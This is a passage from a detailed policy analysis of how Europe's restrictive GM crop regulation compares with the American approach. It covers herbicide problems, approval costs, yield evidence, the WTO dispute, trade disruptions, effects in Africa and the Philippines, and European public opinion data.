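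Glyphosate's safety remains in dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans in 2015, while EFSA judged a cancer risk unlikely, and in 2025 a journal retracted an influential review that had found it safe. The question also matters in Europe, despite its restrictions on GM crops, because European farmers spray glyphosate too. In American fields, glyphosate kills the milkweed that monarch caterpillars eat, but scientists disagree about whether this contributed to the butterfly's decline. The National Academies reviewed the broader environmental evidence and found no conclusive proof that GM crops had caused environmental harm, but noted that long-term changes are hard to trace.

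The damage from dicamba is much easier to trace. As glyphosate became less effective, Monsanto introduced cotton and soybeans that tolerate dicamba, an older herbicide that can evaporate after spraying and drift onto other fields. The company began selling the cotton seed in 2015 and the soybean seed in 2016, before the EPA had approved a less volatile dicamba product to spray on them, and some farmers illegally used older versions. The new products were available in 2017, but drift still injured an estimated 1.5 million hectares of soybeans without the trait that year, according to Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri. Some farmers bought tolerant seed only to protect their crops from their neighbours' spraying.

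The herbicide dicamba caused the injury, but the GM trait gave farmers a reason to spray it over growing crops in summer, when heat makes it more likely to evaporate. The American system was poorly suited to this risk because different agencies handled the seed and the herbicide, and no single decision covered both. Federal courts struck down the EPA's approvals of this use in 2020 and 2024, the first time because the agency had understated the risks. The EPA has since moved to allow it again. European farmers also use dicamba, mainly on maize and cereals, but they have no soybeans that tolerate it.

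## What did Europe's caution cost in innovation and farm output?

By keeping GM crops out of its fields, Europe avoided some of America's farm problems but also gave up any benefits the crops offered. There is strong evidence that commercial development of GM crops largely left Europe. The loss of farm output is harder to measure, and for the crops Europeans mostly grow, it is probably smaller than the figures advocates tend to quote.

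### Trials, approvals and patents

Developers test a new plant in open fields before they apply to sell it, so field trials are an early sign of which crops may reach the market. The US Department of Agriculture authorised 4 outdoor releases of GM plants in 1985, nearly 1,200 in 2002 and about 800 a year over the following decade. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2003 that the number of trials notified in the EU had fallen by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. One authorisation can cover a single plot or many sites, so the trends are safer to compare than the totals.

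The decline continued after the moratorium ended. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth report that EU research on GM crops fell by 90% between 2010 and 2016, and that only five member states had open-field trials in 2017. They also report that Canada has approved 147 plants with novel traits for planting since 1995, while the EU has approved one new GM crop for planting since 2000. The Canadian category includes some plants bred without genetic modification, which exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large.

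Lubieniechi and colleagues argue for lighter regulation, but one of the figures they use is not evidence about GM crops. They write that the EU's share of the world's agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to less than 8% in 2013, but their source is an industry web page about chemical pesticides.

Patents are a poorer measure than trials, because a company can make an invention in one country, patent it in another and sell it in a third. Europeans did much of the early work in plant genetic engineering. A group in Ghent, led by Marc Van Montagu and Jeff Schell, was among the first to put new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*. In gene editing, however, inventors in China and the United States have filed far more plant patents than Europeans have. Strict planting rules cannot fully explain this gap, since China kept GM maize and soybeans out of commercial fields until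 the 2020s, while its government funded a great deal of research.

### BASF and the Amflora potato

Giddings writes in *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022) that European academic laboratories abandoned the field and that the industry moved most of its assets to the Americas. Giddings, who runs a consultancy with industry clients, gives no figures, but some of the departures are well documented. In 2013 Monsanto withdrew its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. The best-known case is the chemical company BASF.

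Ordinary potato starch contains two molecules, amylose and amylopectin. Makers of paper, yarn and glue mostly want amylopectin, and separating the two is expensive. BASF's Amflora potato produced almost pure amylopectin because its developers had switched off the gene for an enzyme that makes amylose. A Swedish company that later became part of BASF's plant business applied for approval in 1996.

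Much of the dispute concerned a marker gene for resistance to certain antibiotics, which the developers had added to identify the cells that had taken up the new DNA. Critics feared that bacteria might acquire the gene. EFSA thought this unlikely to cause harm and had given a favourable opinion by early 2006. The Commission later asked for more advice, and two experts dissented from the resulting opinion in 2009. The Commission approved Amflora in March 2010, after what Lubieniechi and colleagues count as 13 years of examination. Farmers grew it for two seasons, on a few hundred hectares at most.

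In January 2012 BASF announced that it would stop developing GM crops intended only for Europe. It moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and planned to cut about 140 jobs in Europe, though it kept laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. It dropped Amflora at once. A year later it stopped seeking approval for a potato that resisted late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine.

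BASF attributed the move to a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, so the case is evidence of a hostile market as well as slow regulation. Amflora also competed with an amylopectin potato that the Dutch starch cooperative Avebe had bred by conventional methods. That potato needed no GM approval and could give European industry much of the same benefit. Most of the other projects that companies abandoned had no such substitute.

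Europe kept more of the ownership of GM crop development than of the work itself. Three of the four largest developers of GM traits today, BASF, Bayer and Syngenta, have their headquarters in Europe, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. These companies develop GM crops mainly for fields in the Americas. Europe mainly lost the trials, many of the research jobs and the products meant for its own farms.

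### What approval costs

Most public figures on the cost of a new GM trait come from two industry surveys. CropLife International, the trade association of the large pesticide and seed companies, released the first in 2011. It covered the six biggest developers, BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta (ISAAA, *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market*, 2011). The consultancy that ran the survey later broke down the costs (McDougall, 2012). CropLife commissioned a follow-up from another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, and AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) summarises the results.

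| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Companies surveyed | 6 | 4 |
| Average cost of a new trait | $136 million | $115 million |
| Regulatory part of that cost | about $35 million (26%) | about $43 million (38%) |
| Time from discovery to sale | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |

The regulatory part grew even though the total fell. In the 2022 survey, the regulatory phase also took just over half the time, more than eight years.

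Outsiders cannot check these numbers because companies keep the underlying data confidential, and those companies have an interest in showing that regulation is expensive. Both surveys covered only traits approved for planting in two countries and for import in at least five, so they describe the cost of launching a major crop worldwide, not the cost of applying to the EU. People often misquote the surveys. For example, Lubieniechi and colleagues cite the 2022 survey for approval costs of over $100 million, but that total includes discovering and developing the trait. According to McDougall's figures, a new pesticide cost $256 million to bring to market, nearly twice as much as a GM trait.

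Most academic estimates are much lower than the industry's. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, collected more than 70 estimates from 16 countries. Those for the direct cost of compliance ran from $73,000, for one trait in one market, to the industry's $35 million. Much of the range comes from differences in what people count. Economists usually add up the tests and paperwork for a single approval, whereas the industry adds up all the approvals for a global launch. Some economists also include the income that developers, farmers and consumers forgo while they wait, which can exceed the developer's compliance costs.

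### Why small developers and minor crops lost out

A developer pays most of the costs of approval whether farmers plant the crop on a thousand hectares or ten million. Suppose approval costs $35 million and the developer wants to recover that amount over ten years, leaving aside interest and research costs. For a maize variety planted on 10 million hectares each year, approval adds 35 cents per hectare. For a vegetable planted on 20,000 hectares, it adds $175 per hectare.

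Phillips and Williams make a similar calculation for whole countries. If a company earned $10 per hectare, at least 40 maize-growing countries would be too small to repay even the lowest likely approval cost within ten years. Companies have therefore never applied in many countries without GM crops, so those countries have never refused one. Phillips and Williams add that few regulators anywhere, if any, have explicitly rejected a GM crop on safety grounds.

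The same economics apply in countries that welcome the technology. Lubieniechi and colleagues found that multinational companies had developed 89% of the 147 plants with novel traits approved in Canada, and public breeders only one. In Argentina, foreign multinationals accounted for 90% of approvals. Four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed) covered more than 98% of the world's GM area in 2019. Public scientists had some early successes, such as a virus-resistant papaya that reached Hawaiian farmers in 1998, but few have followed in rich countries. Public institutions in some poorer countries have done better, for example with an insect-resistant aubergine in Bangladesh.

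Approval costs are only one reason for this pattern. Large companies also held patents on many of the basic methods. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) suggests that herbicide tolerance and insect resistance dominated early on because they worked well against costly problems in those four crops. Buyers mattered too. American regulators approved Monsanto's insect-resistant potato in 1995, but the company withdrew it in 2001 after large food companies rejected it. A cheaper approval procedure would probably have brought more minor crops to market, but nobody can say how many.

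The rules may therefore have strengthened the large companies that many critics of GM crops most distrusted. European delays contributed to this worldwide, because developers of export crops usually also needed EU import approval.

### What farmers gained elsewhere

The most cited estimate of the benefits to farmers comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which pooled 147 studies of GM maize, soybeans and cotton from around the world. On average, yields were 22% higher than for conventional crops, pesticide use was 37% lower and farmers' profits were 68% higher.

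These averages combine very different results for the two main traits. Insect-resistant crops yielded 25% more and needed 42% less pesticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops yielded 9% more and needed about the same amount of pesticide, though farmers spent less on it because glyphosate was cheap. Profits from herbicide-tolerant crops rose by 64% on average, but the results varied so much that the increase was not statistically significant.

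The profit figures can also make a modest change in the harvest look dramatic, because Klümper and Qaim define profit as revenue minus variable costs such as seed and sprays. A farmer who spends $900 on a crop and sells it for $1,000 earns $100. If the harvest grows by 5% at the same cost, the profit rises by 50%.

The genes in these crops reduce losses to insects and weeds but do not raise the maximum yield of a healthy plant. The benefit therefore depends on how bad the insects and weeds are and how well the farmer already controls them. This fits Klümper and Qaim's finding that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in developed ones.

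Klümper and Qaim also checked for bias. Studies with industry funding did not report significantly larger yield gains, although the estimate was imprecise and could cover only studies that disclosed such funding. Journal articles reported gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. Klümper and Qaim point out that the other publications include reports by campaign groups, some of poor quality. But the difference matters for Europe because, for a herbicide-tolerant crop in a rich country, their statistical model implies a yield gain of about 12% based on journal articles and about zero based on the other publications.

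Another weakness of farm studies is that farmers who adopt GM seed may be better farmers to begin with. Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, avoided this by using national data on 60 crops in 120 countries. They measured how a crop's yield changed after a country allowed GM varieties of it. They compared that change with yield changes for other crops in the same country, which removes the effect of national weather and farm policy. They also compared it with changes for the same crop in countries that kept GM varieties out, which removes the effect of worldwide progress in breeding that crop.

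By this method, GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and without bans on planting the gain would have been $69 billion larger. Without GM crops, the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce as much, an area about the size of Spain. But the gains depended heavily on a country's income and climate. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize could raise the national maize yield by 64% in a country like India. In countries as rich and cool as the United States, they found higher yields only for cotton. Farmers in these richer, cooler countries still had reason to plant the other GM crops, because the crops made pests and weeds cheaper to control. In the EU, cotton grows mainly in Greece and Spain.

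This suggests that most of Europe lost little in yield, but does not prove that it lost nothing. Hansen and Wingender's estimate of the change in maize yields after eleven years in a country like the United States ranges, within the usual margin of error, from a 9% fall to a 28% rise. The National Academies likewise found no significant sign that GM crops had affected the long-term growth of American yields. However, *Heterogeneous Yield Impacts from Adoption of Genetically Engineered Corn* (Lusk, Tack and Hendricks, 2017) examined maize yields by county and found that GM varieties had raised them above the earlier trend, though the effect appeared only after controlling for the weather.

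Romania grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans from 1999 to 2006 and had to stop when it joined the EU. Brookes estimates that the crop earned Romanian farmers about $45 more per hectare each year, mostly because better weed control raised yields. Industry funded Brookes's earlier estimates, which rely on his own choice of representative studies, but the size of the gain is plausible. In Spain, farmers plant Bt maize mainly where corn borers are a serious problem, and most Spanish maize is conventional. The benefit of legal access to a GM crop therefore ranges from substantial to none, depending on the farm.

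### Emissions that Europe might have avoided

If Europe harvested more from the same land, other countries could clear less forest to grow food and feed. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe had grown GM crops as widely as the United States does, annual greenhouse gas emissions would have been lower by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions, although most of the reduction would come from land outside Europe.

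According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, the researchers started with average yield gains in industrialised countries of 9.7% for insect resistance and 6.5% for herbicide tolerance. They applied these gains to five crops in the EU and assumed that every extra tonne grown there would replace a tonne grown elsewhere. The institute, which campaigns for GM crops and employed two of the three researchers, concedes that this assumption probably overstates the benefit. It argues that this is more than offset because the calculation leaves out other countries that might have adopted GM crops if Europe had.

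The yield gains are the weaker part of the estimate. Maize accounts for 21 of the 33 million tonnes and rapeseed for another 9, but Hansen and Wingender found no clear yield gain for these crops in rich, cool countries. If they are right, most of the saving disappears, though it could be real if the farm studies are right. The 33 million tonnes is best read as what would follow if American-style adoption brought the yield gains that farm studies report, not as a measured loss.

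### Comparing Europe with North America

Critics of GM crops compare harvests on each side of the Atlantic. In 2013, Jack Heinemann and colleagues in New Zealand used 50 years of UN data on maize, rapeseed and wheat and found that Western Europe did at least as well without GM crops. *Sustainability and innovation in staple crop production in the US Midwest* (2024), the group's own summary from the Centre for Integrated Research in Biosafety, gives average maize yields for 2001 to 2011 of 9.2 tonnes per hectare in Western Europe and 8.8 in the United States and Canada. The group concluded that breeding and farm management, not GM traits, had driven the growth in yields. According to the Science Societies, Hilbeck and colleagues found similar growth in maize yields from 1995 to 2012 in the United States, Spain and three European countries without GM maize.

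Luis Apiolaza, a forestry researcher, replied that Heinemann's group had ignored yield trends before GM maize arrived, an argument reproduced in Quantum Forest's *Comment on Sustainability and innovation in staple crop production* (2014). From 1961 to 1999, maize yields grew by about 145 kilograms per hectare a year in western Europe and 109 in the United States. Europe started lower and overtook the United States in the 1990s. In the 2000s, as GM maize spread, the United States moved ahead again. One would expect the opposite if the new varieties had had no effect. Apiolaza's figures leave out Canada, which the 8.8-tonne figure includes.

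Heinemann's group had already answered a similar criticism from two Australian scientists. In a statement from the University of Canterbury, the group argued that the years since 1996 were too few to establish a reliable trend, and showed that the comparison favoured Europe again when data for 2011 and 2012 were added. But the American Midwest had a severe drought in 2012. If one dry summer can reverse the result, the comparison is too unstable to detect a gain or loss of a few per cent.

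The two regions also differ in ways that affect yields whichever years are compared. American farms are larger and land is cheaper, so it can be more profitable to farm more land with less fertiliser and fungicide per hectare. Most European rapeseed grows through the winter and yields more than the spring-sown crop that Canada's climate requires. Wheat yields cannot be used to measure the effect of GM crops, since neither region grew GM wheat. To isolate the effect of Europe's rules, an economist would need to compare Europe with a region that had the same weather, soils and farms but different rules.

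The yield comparisons refute the idea that European maize farming fell behind because it lacked GM seed, but they cannot show that the seed would have added nothing. Lubieniechi and colleagues infer too much in the other direction when they attribute slow growth in EU crop productivity, 7% from 1995 to 2019 against 38% in the United States, to a lack of new crop technology. Europe's different mix of crops and its tighter limits on pesticides and fertiliser could also have contributed.

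### The cost of caution and the cost of delay

Any system that demands evidence before approval takes money and time. For maize 1507, three and a half years passed between Pioneer's application and EFSA's first favourable opinion, which is a fair measure of how long the safety review itself took. Almost 22 years have passed since that opinion without a decision on planting, and very little of that wait produced new knowledge about risk.

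Long delays are expensive even when approval eventually comes. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year values a dollar that arrives four years late at 68 cents, and one that arrives 13 years late at 29 cents. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a company cannot budget sensibly for a decision that might take four years or twenty. In that respect, a prompt refusal would have cost Pioneer less than the delay did, since the company could have stopped spending on the application and put the money elsewhere.

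The EU could have kept every safety test and still avoided much of this loss by meeting its own deadlines. Companies would have known when to expect a decision, and governments that objected could have sought the right to ban planting in their own countries, as they eventually did.

Faster decisions might not have saved the European industry, because many shoppers and retailers did not want GM food. But the delay may have added to the opposition, as research on Latin America cited by Hansen and Wingender suggests. Bolivia and Colombia let developers run field trials and risk assessments at the same time, and both authorised GM crops before opposition spread there from Europe. Peru required developers to finish one step before starting the other. Opposition had grown by the time they tried to bring a crop to market, and the attempt failed.

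## What happened to trade, and to countries caught between the two systems?

The EU's rules affected farmers outside Europe because GM crops the EU had not approved could not legally enter its market, even as traces in a shipload of grain. The United States challenged the EU's approval delays at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won on narrow grounds, but European practice changed little. Countries that traded with both sides, or relied on both for aid, had to decide which system to follow.

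### The WTO case

The United States and Canada opened the dispute on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. The WTO gave all three complaints to a single panel. The case became known as EC–Biotech, after the European Communities, the EU's legal name at the WTO at the time. President George W. Bush presented the issue as partly humanitarian. In a speech on 21 May, he said the European ban was hindering the fight against hunger in Africa, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

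The complaints challenged the moratorium as a whole, the EU's slow handling of 27 individual products, and bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed on products the EU had approved.

The main legal test came from the SPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. It lets each country choose its level of protection, but requires countries to base health measures on a risk assessment and to carry out approval procedures without "undue delay".

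The panel published its report in September 2006, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American government's record of the case, lists the findings. The panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which the EU had categorically denied, and that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products. It rejected the other claims against the EU's own conduct, including the claim that the moratorium lacked a risk assessment. The panel considered the moratorium a way of running the approval procedure, not a health measure in itself, so the duty to assess risk did not apply.

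The duty did apply to the national bans, and the panel found that none of them rested on a proper risk assessment. The EU argued that governments may act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. But its own scientific committees had already assessed these products and found no reason to keep them off the market, so its lawyers had to cast doubt on the committees' work to defend the bans.

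The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether they are "like" conventional crops, according to the WTO statements quoted in Fletcher (2006), *WTO GM food ruling ignores safety question*. The second question matters because WTO rules forbid a country to treat imports worse than its own like products. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains that the case also left open whether the EU may require approval before sale and whether its approval procedures were lawful in themselves. The EU's 2003 labelling and traceability rules were not part of the dispute.

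The panel also did not rule on the precautionary principle. The EU argued that it had become a general principle of international law. The panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), observes that no international court had authoritatively accepted this, and the panel declined to take a position because it could settle the case without one. The ruling is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that trade law forbids precaution. The EU lost because it had failed to decide, and its own General Court ruled against the Commission over maize 1507 for the same reason seven years later.

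### The aftermath

The EU did not appeal, and the parties agreed on a deadline for compliance, later extended to January 2008. When the deadline passed, the United States asked for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions, which usually means raising tariffs. The EU objected, which sent the question to arbitration. In February 2008 the two sides asked the arbitrator to stop work. The United States kept the right to restart the arbitration but has not done so, and the Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the dispute as pending.

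Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), both agreed to meet the Commission twice a year to discuss approvals and trade problems. Neither settlement changed EU law, and the panel had not required a change.

In December 2010 the EU said it had authorised 34 GM organisms since the WTO set up the panel, while the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August, according to a WTO (2010) news item. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004 under its new labelling laws, before the WTO ruled. The ruling therefore cannot have caused the restart, though the pending case may have added some pressure. In 2015 the EU moved further from what the complainants wanted on planting when it let governments opt out without evidence of risk.

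### Why maize sales collapsed and soybean sales did not

In the three years before the moratorium, American maize exports to the EU, mostly to Spain and Portugal, averaged about $300 million a year. During the moratorium they fell to less than a tenth of that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The EU had approved some GM maize by then, but American farmers also grew newer varieties that it had not approved, and grain handlers could not practically keep the approved and unapproved maize apart.

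To protect its exports, Argentina's government generally held back new GM varieties until the EU had approved them, a practice that lasted from the late 1990s to about 2012. European policy thus delayed some crops in Argentina, which was otherwise one of the world's most enthusiastic growers of GM crops.

Soybeans took a different course because European farmers need far more protein for their animals than Europe grows. In the year to June 2025, the EU imported 20.1 million tonnes of soybean meal and 14.5 million tonnes of whole beans (eFeedLink, 2025). The beans come mainly from the United States and Brazil, where nearly all soybeans are GM. The United States supplied 4.1 million of the 8.7 million tonnes of beans that the EU imported between July 2025 and mid-March 2026 (UFOP, *EU soybean imports declined*, 2026). This trade was worth $2.15 billion to American farmers in 2025 (USDA, *U.S.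 Soybeans Exports in 2025*).

The difference came from which varieties the EU had approved and had little to do with risk. The EU approved the first glyphosate-tolerant soybean in 1996, before the moratorium, and for more than a decade farmers grew almost no other GM soybean. A soybean cargo could therefore be almost entirely GM and still be legal, whereas a small amount of one unapproved variety could make a whole maize cargo illegal.

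Critics call it inconsistent to import GM crops on this scale while keeping them out of European fields. The two policies are compatible if the worry is weeds, insects and neighbouring farms, because imported feed is not planted, but they are much harder to reconcile if the worry is food safety.

Later trade in maize depended on more than approval rules. In the decade before the 2024–25 season, the EU never took more than 1% of American maize exports, although it had by then approved many GM varieties for import. Then Ukraine had a poor harvest. By March 2025 American shipments to the EU were 87 times as large as a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *US exports record corn shipments to EU as tariffs cast shadow* (2025). Sales reached $1.21 billion in 2025 (USDA, *U.S. Corn Exports in 2025*), about twice the pre-moratorium level after adjusting for inflation. The EU had not changed its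 approval rules. The moratorium explains the collapse around 1998 well, but price and competition from Ukraine probably explain much of the weak trade in later years.

### Asynchronous approval and the LL601 rice

Most of the trade problems after 2004 came from asynchronous approval, in which a crop is legal in the exporting country but not yet in the importing one. USDA's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (2012) lists it among Europe's trade barriers. The EU's usual 0.9% tolerance only determines whether an approved crop needs a label. For unapproved crops the limit was zero, and tests can detect tiny traces. In 2009 European ports turned away American soybeans because the cargoes contained dust from an unapproved maize. In 2011 the EU began tolerating up to 0.1% in animal feed if the crop was legal elsewhere and a European application was pending, but it kept the zero limit for food.

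The best-known contamination case began in August 2006, when the US Department of Agriculture announced that it had found traces of an engineered rice, LL601, in ordinary long-grain rice. Bayer had engineered LL601 to tolerate the herbicide glufosinate and had abandoned the project in 2001. LL601 made up about six grains in every 10,000, and federal officials saw no threat to health, according to the press article *Gene-Altered Profit-Killer*. American investigators never established how LL601 had entered the supply.

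The EU demanded proof that shipments were free of LL601, and European shops removed American rice from their shelves. Rice futures fell by nearly 14% (Johnson, 2011, *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*). Exports to Japan and Russia also declined, according to the German broadcaster DW. Thousands of farmers sued Bayer, which agreed in 2011 to pay $750 million after four years of litigation.

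Li, Wailes and colleagues, in *LL601 Contamination and Its Impact on U.S. Rice Prices*, found a significant but short-lived effect on the American market and little or none on Thailand, the main competitor. The settlement therefore does not measure lasting damage to the market. Still, farmers who had never chosen to grow a GM crop bore the loss, even though there was no evidence that the rice was harmful.

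Europe's rules were only partly to blame. Neither the US nor the EU had approved LL601 rice when it turned up, so the first failure was in American control of field trials. It became a case of asynchronous approval only that November, when the US Department of Agriculture cleared the rice and the EU did not.

Any large importer can cause the same problem. Syngenta sold an insect-resistant maize called Viptera to American farmers before China had approved it, and from late 2013 China rejected cargoes that contained it. Syngenta later paid about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain companies. So even a developer in a country with quick approvals has to wait for the slowest large importer to approve its crop, or sell early and leave farmers and grain companies to bear the risk.

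### Zambia's refusal of food aid

The most bitter argument over Europe's influence concerns the southern African food crisis of 2002. Drought had ruined harvests, and nearly three million Zambians needed food. The United States offered maize, which included GM varieties because American handlers do not separate them from conventional maize. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it in August. He sent a team of scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, and confirmed the refusal in October after they reported back.

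The Zambian government gave several reasons. Zambians eat maize at almost every meal, so the government was not reassured that Americans had eaten smaller amounts in processed foods. Farmers might plant some of the grain, and the new genes could then spread into local maize. Exporters also feared losing European sales of vegetables and baby corn.

Milling the grain first would have dealt with the second concern, the threat to exports, because milled grain cannot grow. Most of the neighbouring countries that objected to whole grain accepted flour, but Zambia refused that too. The threat was small even without milling, since baby corn was the only export vegetable that could have crossed with maize. The health concern was harder to answer in 2002 than it is now, because most of the long feeding trials came later, but no evidence then or since has shown that the maize was dangerous. Aid agencies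 found enough other food to prevent a mass famine, although some rations came late.

American officials accused Europe of frightening Africans away from safe food. The European Commission did not advise Zambia to refuse the maize, but it held that donors should buy food aid within the region and did little to counter the fear of lost exports. European law at the time gave Zambians who already distrusted the maize an argument many people found persuasive, but it could not have forced Zambia to refuse the maize.

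### The Cartagena Protocol

The main international treaty on GM organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, dates from January 2000 and took effect in September 2003. It covers living organisms, such as seeds and whole grain, but not flour or oil. Before the first shipment of GM seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country assesses the risk and gives or refuses consent, and silence does not count as consent. Grain for food, feed or processing falls under a lighter procedure in which importing countries apply their own laws.

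The protocol contains a version of the precautionary principle. Under Article 10(6), a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" a country from making a decision on an import to avoid that harm. The article allows countries to refuse imports but does not require them to. Brazil, India and South Africa all belong to the protocol and grow GM crops on a large scale.

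The United States never joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, and Argentina and Canada signed but did not ratify it. This limited the protocol's force when the EU invoked it in the WTO dispute EC–Biotech. The panel held that it had to take other treaties into account only if they bound all WTO members, and it chose not to rely on this one. A government can therefore follow the protocol in good faith and still face a WTO complaint from an exporting country that hasn't ratified it.

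### Did Europe keep GM crops out of Africa?

In its first submission in EC–Biotech, the United States claimed that the moratorium had contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the EU replied that it was defending every WTO member's right to assess risks before approval. The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg has made the fullest case for the American view. He argues that African governments adopted their suspicion of GM crops from European donors, campaigners and customers, and that this harmed poor farmers who needed the technology.

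Some evidence supports him. A UN programme helped more than a hundred countries draft biosafety laws, many of which resembled Europe's, and German aid supported biosafety work at the African Union. In November 2012 Kenya banned imports of GM food, citing Séralini's rat study, which was later retracted. Hansen and Wingender also estimate that poor, hot countries had the most to gain in yield from GM crops.

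But African governments also helped shape these rules. An Ethiopian scientist, Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, led the developing countries that pressed for a strong Cartagena Protocol, and African officials then drew up a model law stricter than the protocol. Their stated reasons included farmers' freedom to save seed and distrust of foreign companies, neither of which depends on access to the European market.

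African countries also made different choices while facing the same European rules. South Africa has grown GM crops since the late 1990s, including white maize that people eat directly, although the EU is its largest trading partner. Burkina Faso began growing Bt cotton commercially in 2008 and gave it up from 2016 because the fibres were shorter and sold for less. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019. Kenya lifted its ban on GM imports in 2022, during another severe drought, and opponents have fought that decision in court. These decisions tracked fibre quality, local pests, drought and domestic litigation much more closely than changes in EU policy.

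Many governments never received a serious application to approve a GM crop. The calculation by Phillips and Williams implies that many African countries grow too little maize to repay a developer's approval costs. Their farmers often save seed or buy little of it, and for years many of their governments had no law for approving GM crops. European hostility may have made developers less willing to seek approval, but European acceptance would not have created a seed market in those countries.

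Several African governments began with GM cotton, which is consistent with concern about either exports to Europe or public fears at home. Europe does not require labels on GM cotton fibre, so growing it put few exports at risk. It also raised fewer fears at home because people do not eat the fibre. On this evidence, Europe's example strengthened African opponents of GM crops and gave them legal models, but it did not decide the outcome. American officials overstated Europe's influence when they attributed African refusals to it.

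### Golden Rice in the Philippines

Asian governments were also selective. India has allowed GM cotton since 2002, but its environment minister blocked an insect-resistant aubergine in 2010 after the national regulator had cleared it. India's Supreme Court has also held up a GM mustard (*Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked*, Genetic Literacy Project, 2024). The Philippines went further, approving Bt maize in 2002, the first GM food or feed crop in Southeast Asia, and later becoming the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting.

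Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin can blind or kill young children. Two European scientists, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, published the first version in 2000, and public institutes took over much of the later work. Regulation, Greenpeace and the rice's own biology all slowed its progress, though supporters often blame only the first two. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be very useful, and breeders later dropped one improved line because of disappointing yields.

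The Philippine Department of Agriculture issued the planting permit for Golden Rice in July 2021. Opponents, led by the farmers' network MASIPAG and including Greenpeace, then asked the courts for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy for threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals ordered a halt to planting and field testing of Golden Rice and a Bt aubergine until the authorities had resolved the safety and legal questions, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. PhilRice, the state rice institute, acknowledged that the decision revoked the permit.

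The court modified its decision in August 2024 but still barred commercial planting. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. That appeal still appears to be pending, so farmers cannot legally grow the rice commercially.

Europe's role was indirect. Philippine biosafety rules draw on the Cartagena Protocol, and Greenpeace has its headquarters in Amsterdam. But Filipino farmers brought the case, and Filipino judges decided it under a constitution and court rules that contain their own version of the precautionary principle. The country's regulators had reached a decision through a procedure much like Europe's. The courts then stopped the crop, whereas in the EU it was usually politicians who stopped crops.

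The halt does not cover all GM rice. In April 2026 the Philippines approved another variety for planting, with extra iron and zinc meant to reduce anaemia and stunting in children, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes GM crops, and its article describes a workshop it ran for Philippine judges with the local association of the pesticide and seed industry. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG has also objected to the new rice, citing weak safeguards and risks to health, the environment and farmers' livelihoods. The developers still have to register the variety and test its nutritional effect before it reaches many farms.

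## Did stricter rules earn more public trust?

Supporters of strict rules often argue that people accept a new technology more readily when an independent body has checked it and a label lets them avoid it. Opponents reply that strict rules signal danger, because people may reasonably assume that a government would not require special tests and labels for a food unless something were wrong with it. After rules tighten, public opposition should ease if the supporters are right and grow if the opponents are.

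Both arguments can apply to trust in regulators or to acceptance of GM food, which can change independently. For example, someone can trust a food authority completely and still see no reason to eat GM food.

### The fall in European support

The longest record comes from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. From 1996 its interviewers asked people whether GM food should be encouraged. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), by George Gaskell and colleagues, collects the answers. The table gives the percentage who agreed, excluding people with no opinion, in ten of the fifteen countries that were then EU members.

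| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Finland | 65 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 30 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
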